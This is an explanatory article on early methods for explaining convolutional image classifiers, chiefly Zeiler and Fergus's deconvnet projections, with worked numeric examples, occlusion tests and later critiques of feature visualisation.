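# Layer-wise relevance propagation and Zeiler and Fergus feature visualisation: early methods for explaining convolutional networks

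## What convolutional networks compute and what there is to explain

Convolutional networks are the kind of neural network behind most image recognition in the 2010s. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, are two early methods for explaining how they arrive at their outputs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvnet to project the activity of one unit in a trained network back onto the image, showing the pattern that had activated the unit. LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the network's score for one class among the pixels. Other researchers have since built on both methods, tested them, and found some shortcomings.

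Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million parameters to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zeiler and Fergus report that it had an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet 2012 benchmark, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Researchers could read every parameter, but they couldn't tell from the parameters why the network classified a particular photograph as a dog. Zeiler and Fergus argued that without such understanding, people could build better models only by trial and error.

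### The parts of a convolutional classifier

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) write the output of unit j as h_j = F(b_j + Σ_i w_ij·x_i), where x_i are the inputs, w_ij the weights, b_j the bias and F the function. In the networks discussed here, F is nearly always the ReLU (rectifier), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

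Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, rather than from every unit as in older, fully connected networks, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. The units at different positions share the same set of weights, called a filter. In effect, the filter slides across the image and produces one number at each position, which is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern. These numbers form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it outputs a stack of feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide across the whole stack.

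Max pooling, applied between some layers, keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map. This shrinks the map, reduces the effect of small shifts in an object's position, and makes each unit in later layers depend on a larger part of the image. Hadji and Wildes trace most of this design to Fukushima's Neocognitron, which drew on what biologists knew about the visual cortex, and to LeNet, a 1998 network for reading handwriting. They attribute the design's revival in 2012 to the size of the ImageNet collection and the computing power available to process it.

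The network of Zeiler and Fergus, for example, takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes. The first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time. After the ReLU, max pooling over 3 by 3 regions and a step that evens out contrast between maps, the layer outputs 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. Four more convolutional layers follow, and the last outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 values. Two fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every value in the layer below, then lead to the output.

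The network first computes a score for each class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they preferred the score to the probability, because a class can become more probable just because the scores of other classes fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the second score to −2 raises that probability to 0.95, although the first score stays the same. LRP also starts from the score.

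### Backpropagation, on a network small enough to do by hand

The weights come from training. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labelled photographs, using a loss function to measure how far its probabilities were from the correct labels. They repeatedly made small changes to the weights to reduce the loss. Training took about twelve days on one graphics card. Each change requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output down. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method for networks of this general kind.

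Backpropagation can compute derivatives for pixels as well as weights. Holding the weights fixed and applying the chain rule one step further, down to the pixels, gives the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. These derivatives make up the gradient that explanation methods use.

A small network can illustrate both this and the other methods. It has two inputs (x1 = 2 and x2 = 1), three hidden units and no biases, and its output is f = 4·h1 − h2 + 2·h3.

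| Unit | Sum before the ReLU | Output | Weight in f | Derivative after the backward step through the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 − x2 = 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| h2 | x1 + x2 = 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| h3 | x2 − x1 = −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The forward pass gives f = 4·1 − 3 + 2·0 = 1. In the backward pass, the derivatives of f with respect to the hidden outputs are the weights 4, −1 and 2. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and 0 where its input is negative, so the 4 and the −1 stay the same and the 2 becomes zero. (Max pooling similarly passes the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value.) Multiplying the results by the first-layer weights and adding gives the derivatives with respect to the inputs, which are 4·1 + (−1)·1 = 3 for x1 and 4·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −5 for x2.

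The gradient is therefore (3, −5). Raise x1 from 2 to 2.1 and f goes from 1 to 1.3; raise x2 from 1 to 1.1 instead and f drops to 0.5. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives gradient times input, here (6, −5), and these two numbers add up to 1, which is the score. They have to. Near this input the network is just the linear function 3·x1 − 5·x2, and 6 and −5 are its two terms. (With biases, the terms would miss the score by whatever the biases contribute.)

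The qualification "near this input" matters because setting x1 to 0 leaves f unchanged, rather than lowering it by 6 as the local behaviour would suggest. At x1 = 0, h1 is zero, h3 becomes active, and f is −1 + 2 = 1, as before.

### Two different questions

Finding out what sort of input makes a given unit respond is usually called feature visualisation, and finding out which pixels of a particular image produced a particular output is usually called attribution. An attribution method assigns each pixel a number, and these numbers displayed as an image form a heatmap.

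In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguished feature visualization from attribution much as above, and noted that some of the literature had used "feature visualization" as a name for attribution. Farhadi and Pratt's University of Washington lecture *Visualizing and Understanding* (2026) still covers what models have learned and input pixels under separate headings. LRP is plainly an attribution method. The deconvnet is harder to classify because Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what units respond to, but each of their pictures is specific to one image.

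### Gradients as explanations of single decisions

Attribution by gradient predates both methods. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a two-class decision as the gradient of the positive class's predicted probability at the data point being classified. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as that feature increases, and the size shows how strongly.

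"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" did not study deep networks. Its most substantial test used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that outputs class probabilities, to predict which of 6,512 chemical compounds cause mutations. The model received counts of 142 molecular substructures for each compound, and the gradients measured how the predicted probability of mutagenicity changed with each count. Chemists already knew ten of these substructures as likely causes of mutations, and nine of the ten had mostly positive gradients across the 4,512 test compounds. Epoxides make most molecules mutagenic but have no such effect in steroids, and the epoxide gradient for steroids was just below zero, in agreement with the chemistry. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception, which seems to me the best argument in the paper for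 explaining decisions one at a time.

In a second test, on handwritten digits, the classifier had to tell a "two" from an "eight". The gradient picked out missing strokes that would have turned the two into an eight. This is a reasonable explanation of why the digit is not an eight, but it relies on pixels where nothing was drawn. A gradient therefore has more to do with what would change the output than with what produced it.

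Baehrens and colleagues identified a worse problem with their own method. The gradient is zero where the class probability peaks, so the method can fail to explain some of the classifier's most confident decisions. They suggested using second derivatives there, which give the axis along which the probability changes fastest but not a direction along it, and they acknowledged that this also fails where the probability is completely flat. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient method to convolutional networks, taking the gradient of the class score.

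### Why the first layer is easy to look at

Researchers had long visualised first-layer features simply by printing the filters. A first-layer filter in Zeiler and Fergus's network is a 7 by 7 grid with three weights in each cell, one for each colour plane, which is the same format as a tiny colour picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues observed in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that such pictures typically show edges when the training data are natural images and pen strokes when they are digits.

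The picture also shows, up to scale, the input patch that activates a first-layer unit most among all patches of the same Euclidean length. In the small network, h1 has weights (1, −1), so the input of length 1 that activates it most is (0.71, −0.71).

This doesn't work for the second layer, where each filter slides across 96 feature maps, so each cell holds 96 weights, too many to show as a single colour. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compressed the many channels into three so that they could be displayed, but warned that the resulting pictures reveal little about a unit's role. A weight from a first-layer unit means little until we know what that unit responds to.

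In 2008, Lee and colleagues drew second-layer units roughly by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight to the unit above, and keeping only the strongest connections. Erhan and colleagues objected that this sum leaves out the nonlinearity between the layers. Their objection holds in the small network, where the weighted sum of the three filters is 4·(1, −1) − (1, 1) + 2·(−1, 1) = (1, −3). This would be the network's gradient if all three ReLUs were active at once, but they never are, because h1 is active only when x1 is larger than x2, and h3 only when x1 is smaller.

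### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues proposed activation maximisation, which keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the input a unit responds to most. This input is x* = arg max h(x) over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ, where h is the unit's activation and ρ is a fixed overall strength. Without that limit, a search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The procedure starts from an image of random pixels. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels by backpropagation, moves the image a step in that direction, rescales it to the average strength of real examples, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

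They tried it on two kinds of three-layer network, neither of them convolutional, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural image patches of 12 by 12. Some third-layer units produced shapes like half-formed digits. On the patches, units in higher layers produced corners and gratings. They were surprised that nine random starting points mostly led to the same picture for a given unit.

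That was not guaranteed, because the small network's output has two peaks among inputs of length 1, 5.66 at (0.71, −0.71) and 2.83 at (−0.71, 0.71), and the starting point determines which one the search reaches. Neither peak explains why the input (2, 1) scored 1. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) likewise says of the method in general that it can give insight into what a model has learned but does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions.

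Results from different starting points no longer agreed once Erhan and colleagues moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels. In larger networks, Olah and colleagues found that an unconstrained search ends in noise, meaning fine-grained patterns that strongly excite the unit but do not occur in real photographs. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) got clearer pictures in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* by adding regularisation, which means constraints that steer the search towards natural-looking images. Even with good pictures, some units turned out to respond to strange mixtures. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and they took such cases as a sign that the single unit may be the wrong thing to visualise.

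In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that activation maximisation needs a careful choice of starting image and gives no information about a unit's invariances, that is, how much an input can vary while the unit stays active. Le and colleagues had tried in 2010 to estimate these invariances from second derivatives around the input that most activates the unit, but Zeiler and Fergus thought this approximation was far too simple for higher layers. They instead started from real photographs that strongly activated a feature map and traced each activation back to the pixels.

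## How a deconvolutional network projects a feature back to the image

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to trace an activation back to the pixels. The deconvnet applies the same filters and pooling regions as the original network, in reverse order, and has no parameters of its own.

### The steps, on an image of five pixels

A one-dimensional image with five pixels is enough to show how the projection works. The network has a single filter, (1, −1), so each unit computes one pixel minus the pixel to its right. Max pooling then keeps the larger value in each pair of units, which gives two pooled units, p1 and p2. The table shows the forward pass to p1 and the projection back to the pixels for two images.

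| Step | Image A: (1, 4, 2, 1, 3) | Image B: (4, 2, 1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the filter | (−3, 2, 1, −2) | (2, 1, 0, −2) |
| ReLU | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Pool in pairs | p1 = 2, p2 = 1 | p1 = 2, p2 = 0 |
| Switch for p1 | position 2 | position 1 |
| Keep only p1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unpool | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rectify | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Apply the transposed filter | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0, 0, 0) |

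The forward pass runs as usual, but it also stores the position of the largest value in each pooling region. This position, called the switch, is needed because max pooling cannot be undone from its output alone. If pooling a pair of values gives 2, for example, the 2 could have come from either position.

Zeiler and Fergus then set every activation in the layer to zero except the one they wanted to examine, so that whatever arrives at the pixels comes from that activation. In the fifth layer of their network, this means zeroing all but one of the 9,216 values.

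Unpooling puts the maximum value back at the position stored in the switch and fills the rest of the region with zeros. This only approximately inverts pooling, because the smaller values are lost, but it keeps the pattern in its original place.

Feature maps in the original network are never negative, because they have been through a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus argued that a valid reconstruction of such a map should not be negative either, so they passed the reconstructed signal through a ReLU as well. This changes nothing in the table, because the unpooled values are already zero or positive.

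The last step goes from the feature map to the layer beneath it. Each value in the map multiplies a copy of the filter, which is added to the layer where the unit took its input. Here the value 2 at position 2 adds 2·(1, −1) to pixels 2 and 3. Overlapping copies add up. The forward filtering can be written as a matrix with one row per unit and one column per pixel. The backward step uses the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, which is why the filters are called transposed. In practice the program flips each filter vertically and horizontally and slides it across the map. In one dimension the flipped filter is (−1, 1), and sliding it across (0, 2, 0, 0), with an extra zero at each end, gives the same result, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The idea comes from autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, some of which encode with one set of weights and decode with its transpose.

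Image B shows why the switches matter. Both images give p1 the value 2, so the activation alone doesn't distinguish them. But the drop from 4 to 2 is one pixel further left in image B, and the switch and the projection shift left with it.

### Going down through several layers

In a deeper network, the filtering step reconstructs the pooled maps of the layer below, and the same steps repeat from there. From the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, the signal goes through five rounds of rectifying and filtering, but only three include unpooling, because layers three and four have no pooling. The deconvnet leaves out the step that evens out contrast between feature maps. The final result is not rectified, so a projection can contain negative pixels. Negative values are valid inputs because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every photograph before feeding it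 to the network.

Rectification first makes a difference at the second layer. Suppose a unit in that layer computes p1 − p2, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for image A. On the way down, its transposed filter gives 1 for p1 and −1 for p2, and unpooling with the switches for image A gives (0, 1, −1, 0). The ReLU removes the −1, leaving (0, 1, 0, 0), which projects to (0, 1, −1, 0, 0). Without the ReLU, the projection would be (0, 1, −2, 1, 0).

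So the ReLU has removed p2 from the picture, even though p2 lowered this unit's activation in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus justified the step by the need for valid feature maps, but it also means that their pictures show what raised a unit's activation and omit what lowered it. They also tried the rule that backpropagation uses, which blocks the signal wherever the ReLU output was zero in the forward pass, and reported that the pictures were much less clear.

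### Earlier deconvolutional networks

The deconvnet began as a way of learning features without labels. In *Deconvolutional Networks*, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) treated an image as a sum of feature maps convolved with filters:

y_c = Σ_k z_k ∗ f_{k,c}

Here y_c is colour channel c of the image, z_k is feature map k, f_{k,c} is the filter that links them, and ∗ stands for convolution. A convolutional network computes its feature maps directly from the image. In this model the maps are unknown, and finding them requires undoing a convolution, as in sharpening a blurred photograph, which is why the network is called "deconvolutional".

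Many sets of maps can produce the same image, so Zeiler and colleagues looked for the ones that minimised

C = (λ/2) Σ_c ‖Σ_k z_k ∗ f_{k,c} − y_c‖² + Σ_k |z_k|^p

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the image. The second, usually with p = 1, penalises activity in the maps, so that a few strong activations have to account for most of the image. λ sets the balance between the two. Training alternated between improving the maps and improving the filters, with the other held fixed each time. On photographs of fruit and vegetables and of city scenes, the network learned edges in the first layer, corners, curves and T-junctions in the second, and boxes and groups of parallel lines in the third. The method was slow because every new image required its own optimisation, which took 55 seconds for the third layer on an image of 150 by 150 pixels.

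That model had no pooling, and therefore no switches. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added both in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. They wanted to solve two problems. Larger structures come in many more variants than edges do, and a model that stored every possible corner or junction separately would need far too many features. Also, earlier layered models had trained each layer to reconstruct only the layer directly below, so that the upper layers lost touch with the pixels. With switches, one feature could adapt its shape to each image, and every layer could reconstruct the image itself:

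ŷ = F_1 U_1 F_2 U_2 … F_l z_l

The network passes the feature maps z_l of layer l through that layer's filters F_l, then through the unpooling step U and filters of the layer below, and so on down to the reconstructed image ŷ. When the switches are fixed, the whole chain is linear, which made the gradients for training easy to compute.

Zeiler and colleagues also tested unpooling without the right switches, either placing each value in the centre of its region or spreading it evenly over all positions, as other models of the time did. This made the reconstructions jittery or blurred, and a classifier that used them became less accurate.

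By 2011 most of the later visualisation method was in place. To inspect a feature, Zeiler and colleagues took its strongest activation over the training set and projected it down to the pixels, using the switches from the image that produced it. For some features they showed the 25 strongest activations. There was not yet a way to do this for a network trained as a classifier. In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) describes an early attempt on a network for small images. His description includes unpooling and transposed filters but not rectification. With max pooling, the projection of a horse photograph kept many of the edges, while average pooling, which has no largest value to locate, gave a picture with no recognisable structure.

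Zeiler and Fergus then applied the method to their ImageNet network in 2013. The 2011 model used filters that mapped features down to the image, and training adjusted them to reconstruct the image well. In the ImageNet network, the filters mapped the image up to features and were trained to classify photographs. Zeiler and Fergus did not train the reverse pass, so it was never optimised for accurate reconstruction.

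### How to read a projection

Each projection is specific to one image, but the filters are the same for every image, so the image affects the backward pass only through the switches and the size of the chosen activation. The size only scales the projection, so doubling the activation doubles every value. Adding 10 to every pixel of image A changes neither the activations nor the switches, and so leaves the projection the same, because the unit responds to a difference between neighbouring pixels. The projection therefore doesn't show the image's overall brightness.

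Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a projection resembles a small piece of the original image, with structures weighted by how much they contribute to the activation. This is a reasonable guide to looking at the pictures, but the weights don't generally add up to the activation, as arithmetical contributions would. In image A, pixel 2 contributes 4·1 = 4 to p1 and pixel 3 contributes 2·(−1) = −2, which add up to the activation of 2. The projection has 2 and −2 at those pixels, which add up to zero. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless puts the deconvnet in the same class as gradient methods and LRP, because all of them start from an activation and work out, layer by layer, what each lower unit contributed to it. The methods do share this outline, but they differ in what they count as a contribution.

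A projection is also not an exact inverse. In the 2013 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the transposed filters invert the filtering step, but in the version published in 2014 they changed this to "approximately invert". The five-pixel example shows why: running the projection (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) forward through the network gives p1 a value of 4, twice the activation it came from. Transposing a filter sends the signal back through the same connections but doesn't in general restore its size, and the projection doesn't recover pixels 1, 4 and 5 at all.

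The pictures are also not samples from a generative model, as Zeiler and Fergus stated explicitly. The 2010 network was generative, so Zeiler and colleagues could produce new images by switching on features at random, each about as often as it had occurred in the training set. The 2013 deconvnet has no such process, and it needs a photograph to supply the switches that determine where the values go. But unlike the result of activation maximisation, a projection comes from a real input that activated the unit.

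Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged the limitation that a projection shows a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer. A classifier's decision depends on many activations at once. Other researchers later tried to show a whole layer together with network inversion. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes this method as reconstructing an image from all of a layer's feature maps. The result shows how much information about the image the layer has kept, but not which part of the image activated a particular unit.

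Zeiler and Fergus also suggested that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, because the network had learned to tell classes apart. That claim seems too strong for any single picture. The backward pass starts from a feature and never uses the class score, so it doesn't measure how much that feature contributed to the network's classification.

### Nine activations at a time

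A single projection also shows little about a feature's invariances, so Zeiler and Fergus showed several. For each feature map they displayed, they searched the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs not used in training, for the nine strongest activations. They projected each one separately, with its own switches, and arranged the results in a three-by-three grid. A pattern common to all nine is a good candidate for what the feature responds to, and the differences show how far the pattern can vary. Unlike the earlier estimates from second derivatives, this method needs no formula for the shape of the invariance.

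Zeiler and Fergus put the nine photograph patches that produced the activations next to each grid of projections. The patches vary more than the projections, because a patch contains everything in that part of the image, while a projection shows only the structure that the backward pass traces. Comparing them helps most when the patches seem to have nothing in common, as with one fifth-layer feature whose projections showed the grass behind the objects. The patches also help readers interpret the projections, since a projected texture can be hard to recognise without the photograph.

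Zeiler and Fergus chose the feature maps for layers two to five at random, but the grid shows only each map's nine strongest activations. A fifth-layer map has 36 pooled values for each photograph, or 1.8 million over the whole validation set. A feature whose nine strongest activations all come from photographs of dogs may still respond, more weakly, to many other things.

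## What Zeiler and Fergus found in their network

Zeiler and Fergus's projections showed that second-layer maps in their ImageNet network responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer maps responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Fourth-layer maps were more specific to particular classes, with one responding to dog faces and another to birds' legs. The fifth-layer projections showed whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses, though one map in that layer responded to the grass behind objects rather than to the objects themselves.

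Zeiler and Fergus judged this progression by eye, but another of their experiments supports it. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to sort the photographs in Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object categories. Accuracy was 44.8% with the first layer's output, 72.3% with the third's and 86.2% with the fifth's. The categories therefore become easier to separate in higher layers, although this doesn't show that any single map stands for a category.

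The features were also useful outside ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus kept the first seven layers fixed and retrained only the softmax classifier on Caltech-256. With 60 training photographs per class, they reached 74.2% accuracy, against a previous best of 55.2%. On PASCAL 2012, where a photograph can contain several objects, the network reached 79.0%, below the leading method's 82.2%.

Zeiler and Fergus tested invariance directly by shifting, scaling and rotating five photographs and measuring how much the features changed. Small transformations had a large effect on the first layer but a much smaller one on the seventh. The network's output was stable when they shifted or scaled a photograph, but generally not when they rotated it.

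They also followed the features through training, projecting each map's strongest activation at eight points from the first to the 64th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training photographs). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train until the network has fully converged. Some pictures changed suddenly because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation, so a sudden change in a picture need not mean that the feature itself changed suddenly.

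### How the pictures led to a redesign

Zeiler and Fergus also rebuilt the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues and examined its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer projections showed aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart make a fine pattern look like a coarse one. The first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time, a stride of 4. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels can produce the same values as stripes that repeat every 20. The two can be told apart by sampling every two pixels.

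Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the stride from 4 to 2. The second-layer pictures no longer showed aliasing, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead". The table gives error rates on the validation photographs for single networks. Top-1 error counts every photograph for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error only those where the correct class is not among its five most probable. (The 16.4% that Krizhevsky and colleagues achieved in 2012 came from five networks combined.)

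| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt Krizhevsky network | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| The same without layers 3 and 4 | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| The same without layers 6 and 7 | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| The same without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.3% | 50.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The redesign lowered top-5 error by 1.6 percentage points, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the visualisations. Zeiler and Fergus changed the first-layer filter size and stride together. They also used a stride of 2 in the second layer and dense connections in layers 3 to 5, where Krizhevsky and colleagues had needed sparse ones to split their network across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus report no run that changed only one of these things. Halving the first-layer stride also makes each filter in that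 layer produce about four times as many values, so some of the gain may have come from more computation.

Only part of the diagnosis depended on the deconvnet. Researchers could already see the gap in the middle frequencies by printing the first-layer filters, but they needed projections to see the aliasing in the second layer. The pictures did point to a part of the network that was worth changing, which trial and error does not do. But Zeiler and Fergus gained another half a point by adding feature maps to the middle layers, a change they did not attribute to any picture.

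The other rows of the table come from a separate experiment on depth. Removing two middle layers or the two fully connected layers raised top-5 error by about four points, and removing all four raised it by 32. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth matters more than any one section of the network.

### Covering part of the image

A network could label a photograph correctly by recognising the background instead of the object. To find out whether theirs did, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. This method, occlusion sensitivity, requires no backward pass or access to the weights, but it needs a separate forward pass for every position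 of the square.

One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, so the network was relying on the dog, at least in this photograph. When the face was covered but the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

In the other two photographs, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to something other than what the classifier relied on. For a car, the map responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the map responded to faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explained that the classifier uses many feature maps at once. The projection for the car, seen alone, could have suggested that the network recognised it by the lettering.

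Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to check the projections. Activity in the feature map fell strongly when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. They concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds" to the structure that stimulates the map, and that this result validated their other pictures.

In the five-pixel network from the previous section, the pooled unit p1 had the value 2 for image A, (1, 4, 2, 1, 3), and its projection was (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Setting pixel 1, 4 or 5 to zero leaves p1 at 2. Setting pixel 2 to zero lowers it to 1, and setting pixel 3 to zero raises it to 4. Occlusion and projection therefore both identify pixels 2 and 3 as the only ones that matter. But the occlusion results would be equally consistent with a projection of (0, 5, 5, 0, 0), which shows a bright bar instead of a drop in brightness. So the occlusion test can reveal that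 a projection highlights the wrong place, but it can't confirm the pattern shown there. Agreement about the place is also less impressive because the switches already put the projected values back roughly where they came from.

The evidence was also limited to three photographs with one feature map each, and Zeiler and Fergus compared the maps by eye. They summed the activity over each whole map, whereas a projection starts from a single activation.

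Occlusion also has problems as a standard of comparison. Setting pixel 2 to zero leaves p1 at 1 instead of lowering it to zero, because the drop from pixel 1 to the covered pixel is a new edge that activates the unit. The result also depends on the shade of the square, since a square with the value 2 would change nothing at pixel 3, which already has that value. If a car has two visible wheels, covering one of them may barely lower the class probability even if the network relies on wheels. Researchers still later developed pixel removal into a way of scoring heatmaps.

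### Matching parts in different photographs

Nothing in a convolutional network's design tells it that the left eye of one dog corresponds to the left eye of another. Zeiler and Fergus wondered whether theirs had learned such correspondences anyway. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and measured how a layer's features changed. For photograph i the change is

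ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

where x_i is the layer's output for the original photograph and x̃_i its output for the covered one. They then compared the signs of these changes for every pair of photographs. If the changes for two dogs were (3, −1, 0, 2) and (1, −2, 0, −1), for example, the signs would differ in one entry out of four, a score of 0.25. A low score means that covering the part changes the features in much the same way in every dog.

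| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes and nose had lower scores than random parts, which Zeiler and Fergus took as a sign of some correspondence. The difference almost disappeared in layer 7, and they suggested that this might be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

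Position could explain the same numbers. The fifth layer's output is still arranged by place in the image, and in photographs of dogs facing the camera the left eye may be in roughly the same place each time. Covering it would then change the same entries of the feature vector even if the network did not represent eyes. The random patches were presumably in a different place each time. The seventh layer is fully connected and loses this arrangement, so the difference should shrink there. Zeiler and Fergus report no control for position, and with only five dogs the result is at best suggestive.

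### Whether the strongest activations show what a unit does

The layer-by-layer findings are all based on each feature map's strongest activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls this approach "dataset search" and notes that it takes a lot of computation, that the dataset may lack informative images, and that it can be hard to tell which part of an image matters. Projections and cropped patches both help with the last problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that whole images are often uninformative for early-layer features, which may respond to a single small patch, so it shows the patches instead, as Zeiler and Fergus did.

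A more serious objection, which Fergus co-authored, came in the same year as the original paper. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and then for those that gave the highest value of a randomly weighted sum of units. For both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the images in the second group seemed to have as much in common as those in the first. Nine similar-looking photographs are therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role, since an arbitrary mixture of units can also produce such a set.

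Szegedy and colleagues also relied on visual judgement. In later measurements cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. Mixed units like the one for cats, foxes and cars may still be common, though. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in the hidden fully connected layers tend to respond to several kinds of image.

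Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that synthesised pictures can be completely misleading. They added a few units to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, that detect whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image and pass on a different signal in each case. One unit responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation for that unit produced a picture of a doughnut. They could do the same to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

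Geirhos and colleagues next tested GoogLeNet without tampering with it. They compared the activations produced by a synthesised picture of a class with those produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes. Deconvnet projections avoid this problem because they start from real photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have found ways to manipulate natural examples as well.

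They also proved a limit on what maxima can reveal. Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If the unit could be part of any neural network, this knowledge can't guarantee a correct guess even about whether a new input's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of that range. For example, two units could respond most strongly to the same nine photographs, all of dogs, while one responds almost as strongly to wheels and the other doesn't respond to them at all. The theorem doesn't establish how often the strongest activations mislead people about networks that researchers train in practice.

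In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a feature map in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were images synthesised by activation maximisation, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts did no better than lay people. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still describe the images that current methods synthesise as often unrecognisable.

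Borowski and colleagues did not test deconvnet projections, so their study doesn't show whether projections add anything to the photographs. It does support showing real photograph patches beside the projections. The 92% is close to a best case, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature map's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Photographs worked better than synthesised pictures in all nine, with accuracy around 80%, but they warned that performance "breaks down dramatically" as the task gets harder.

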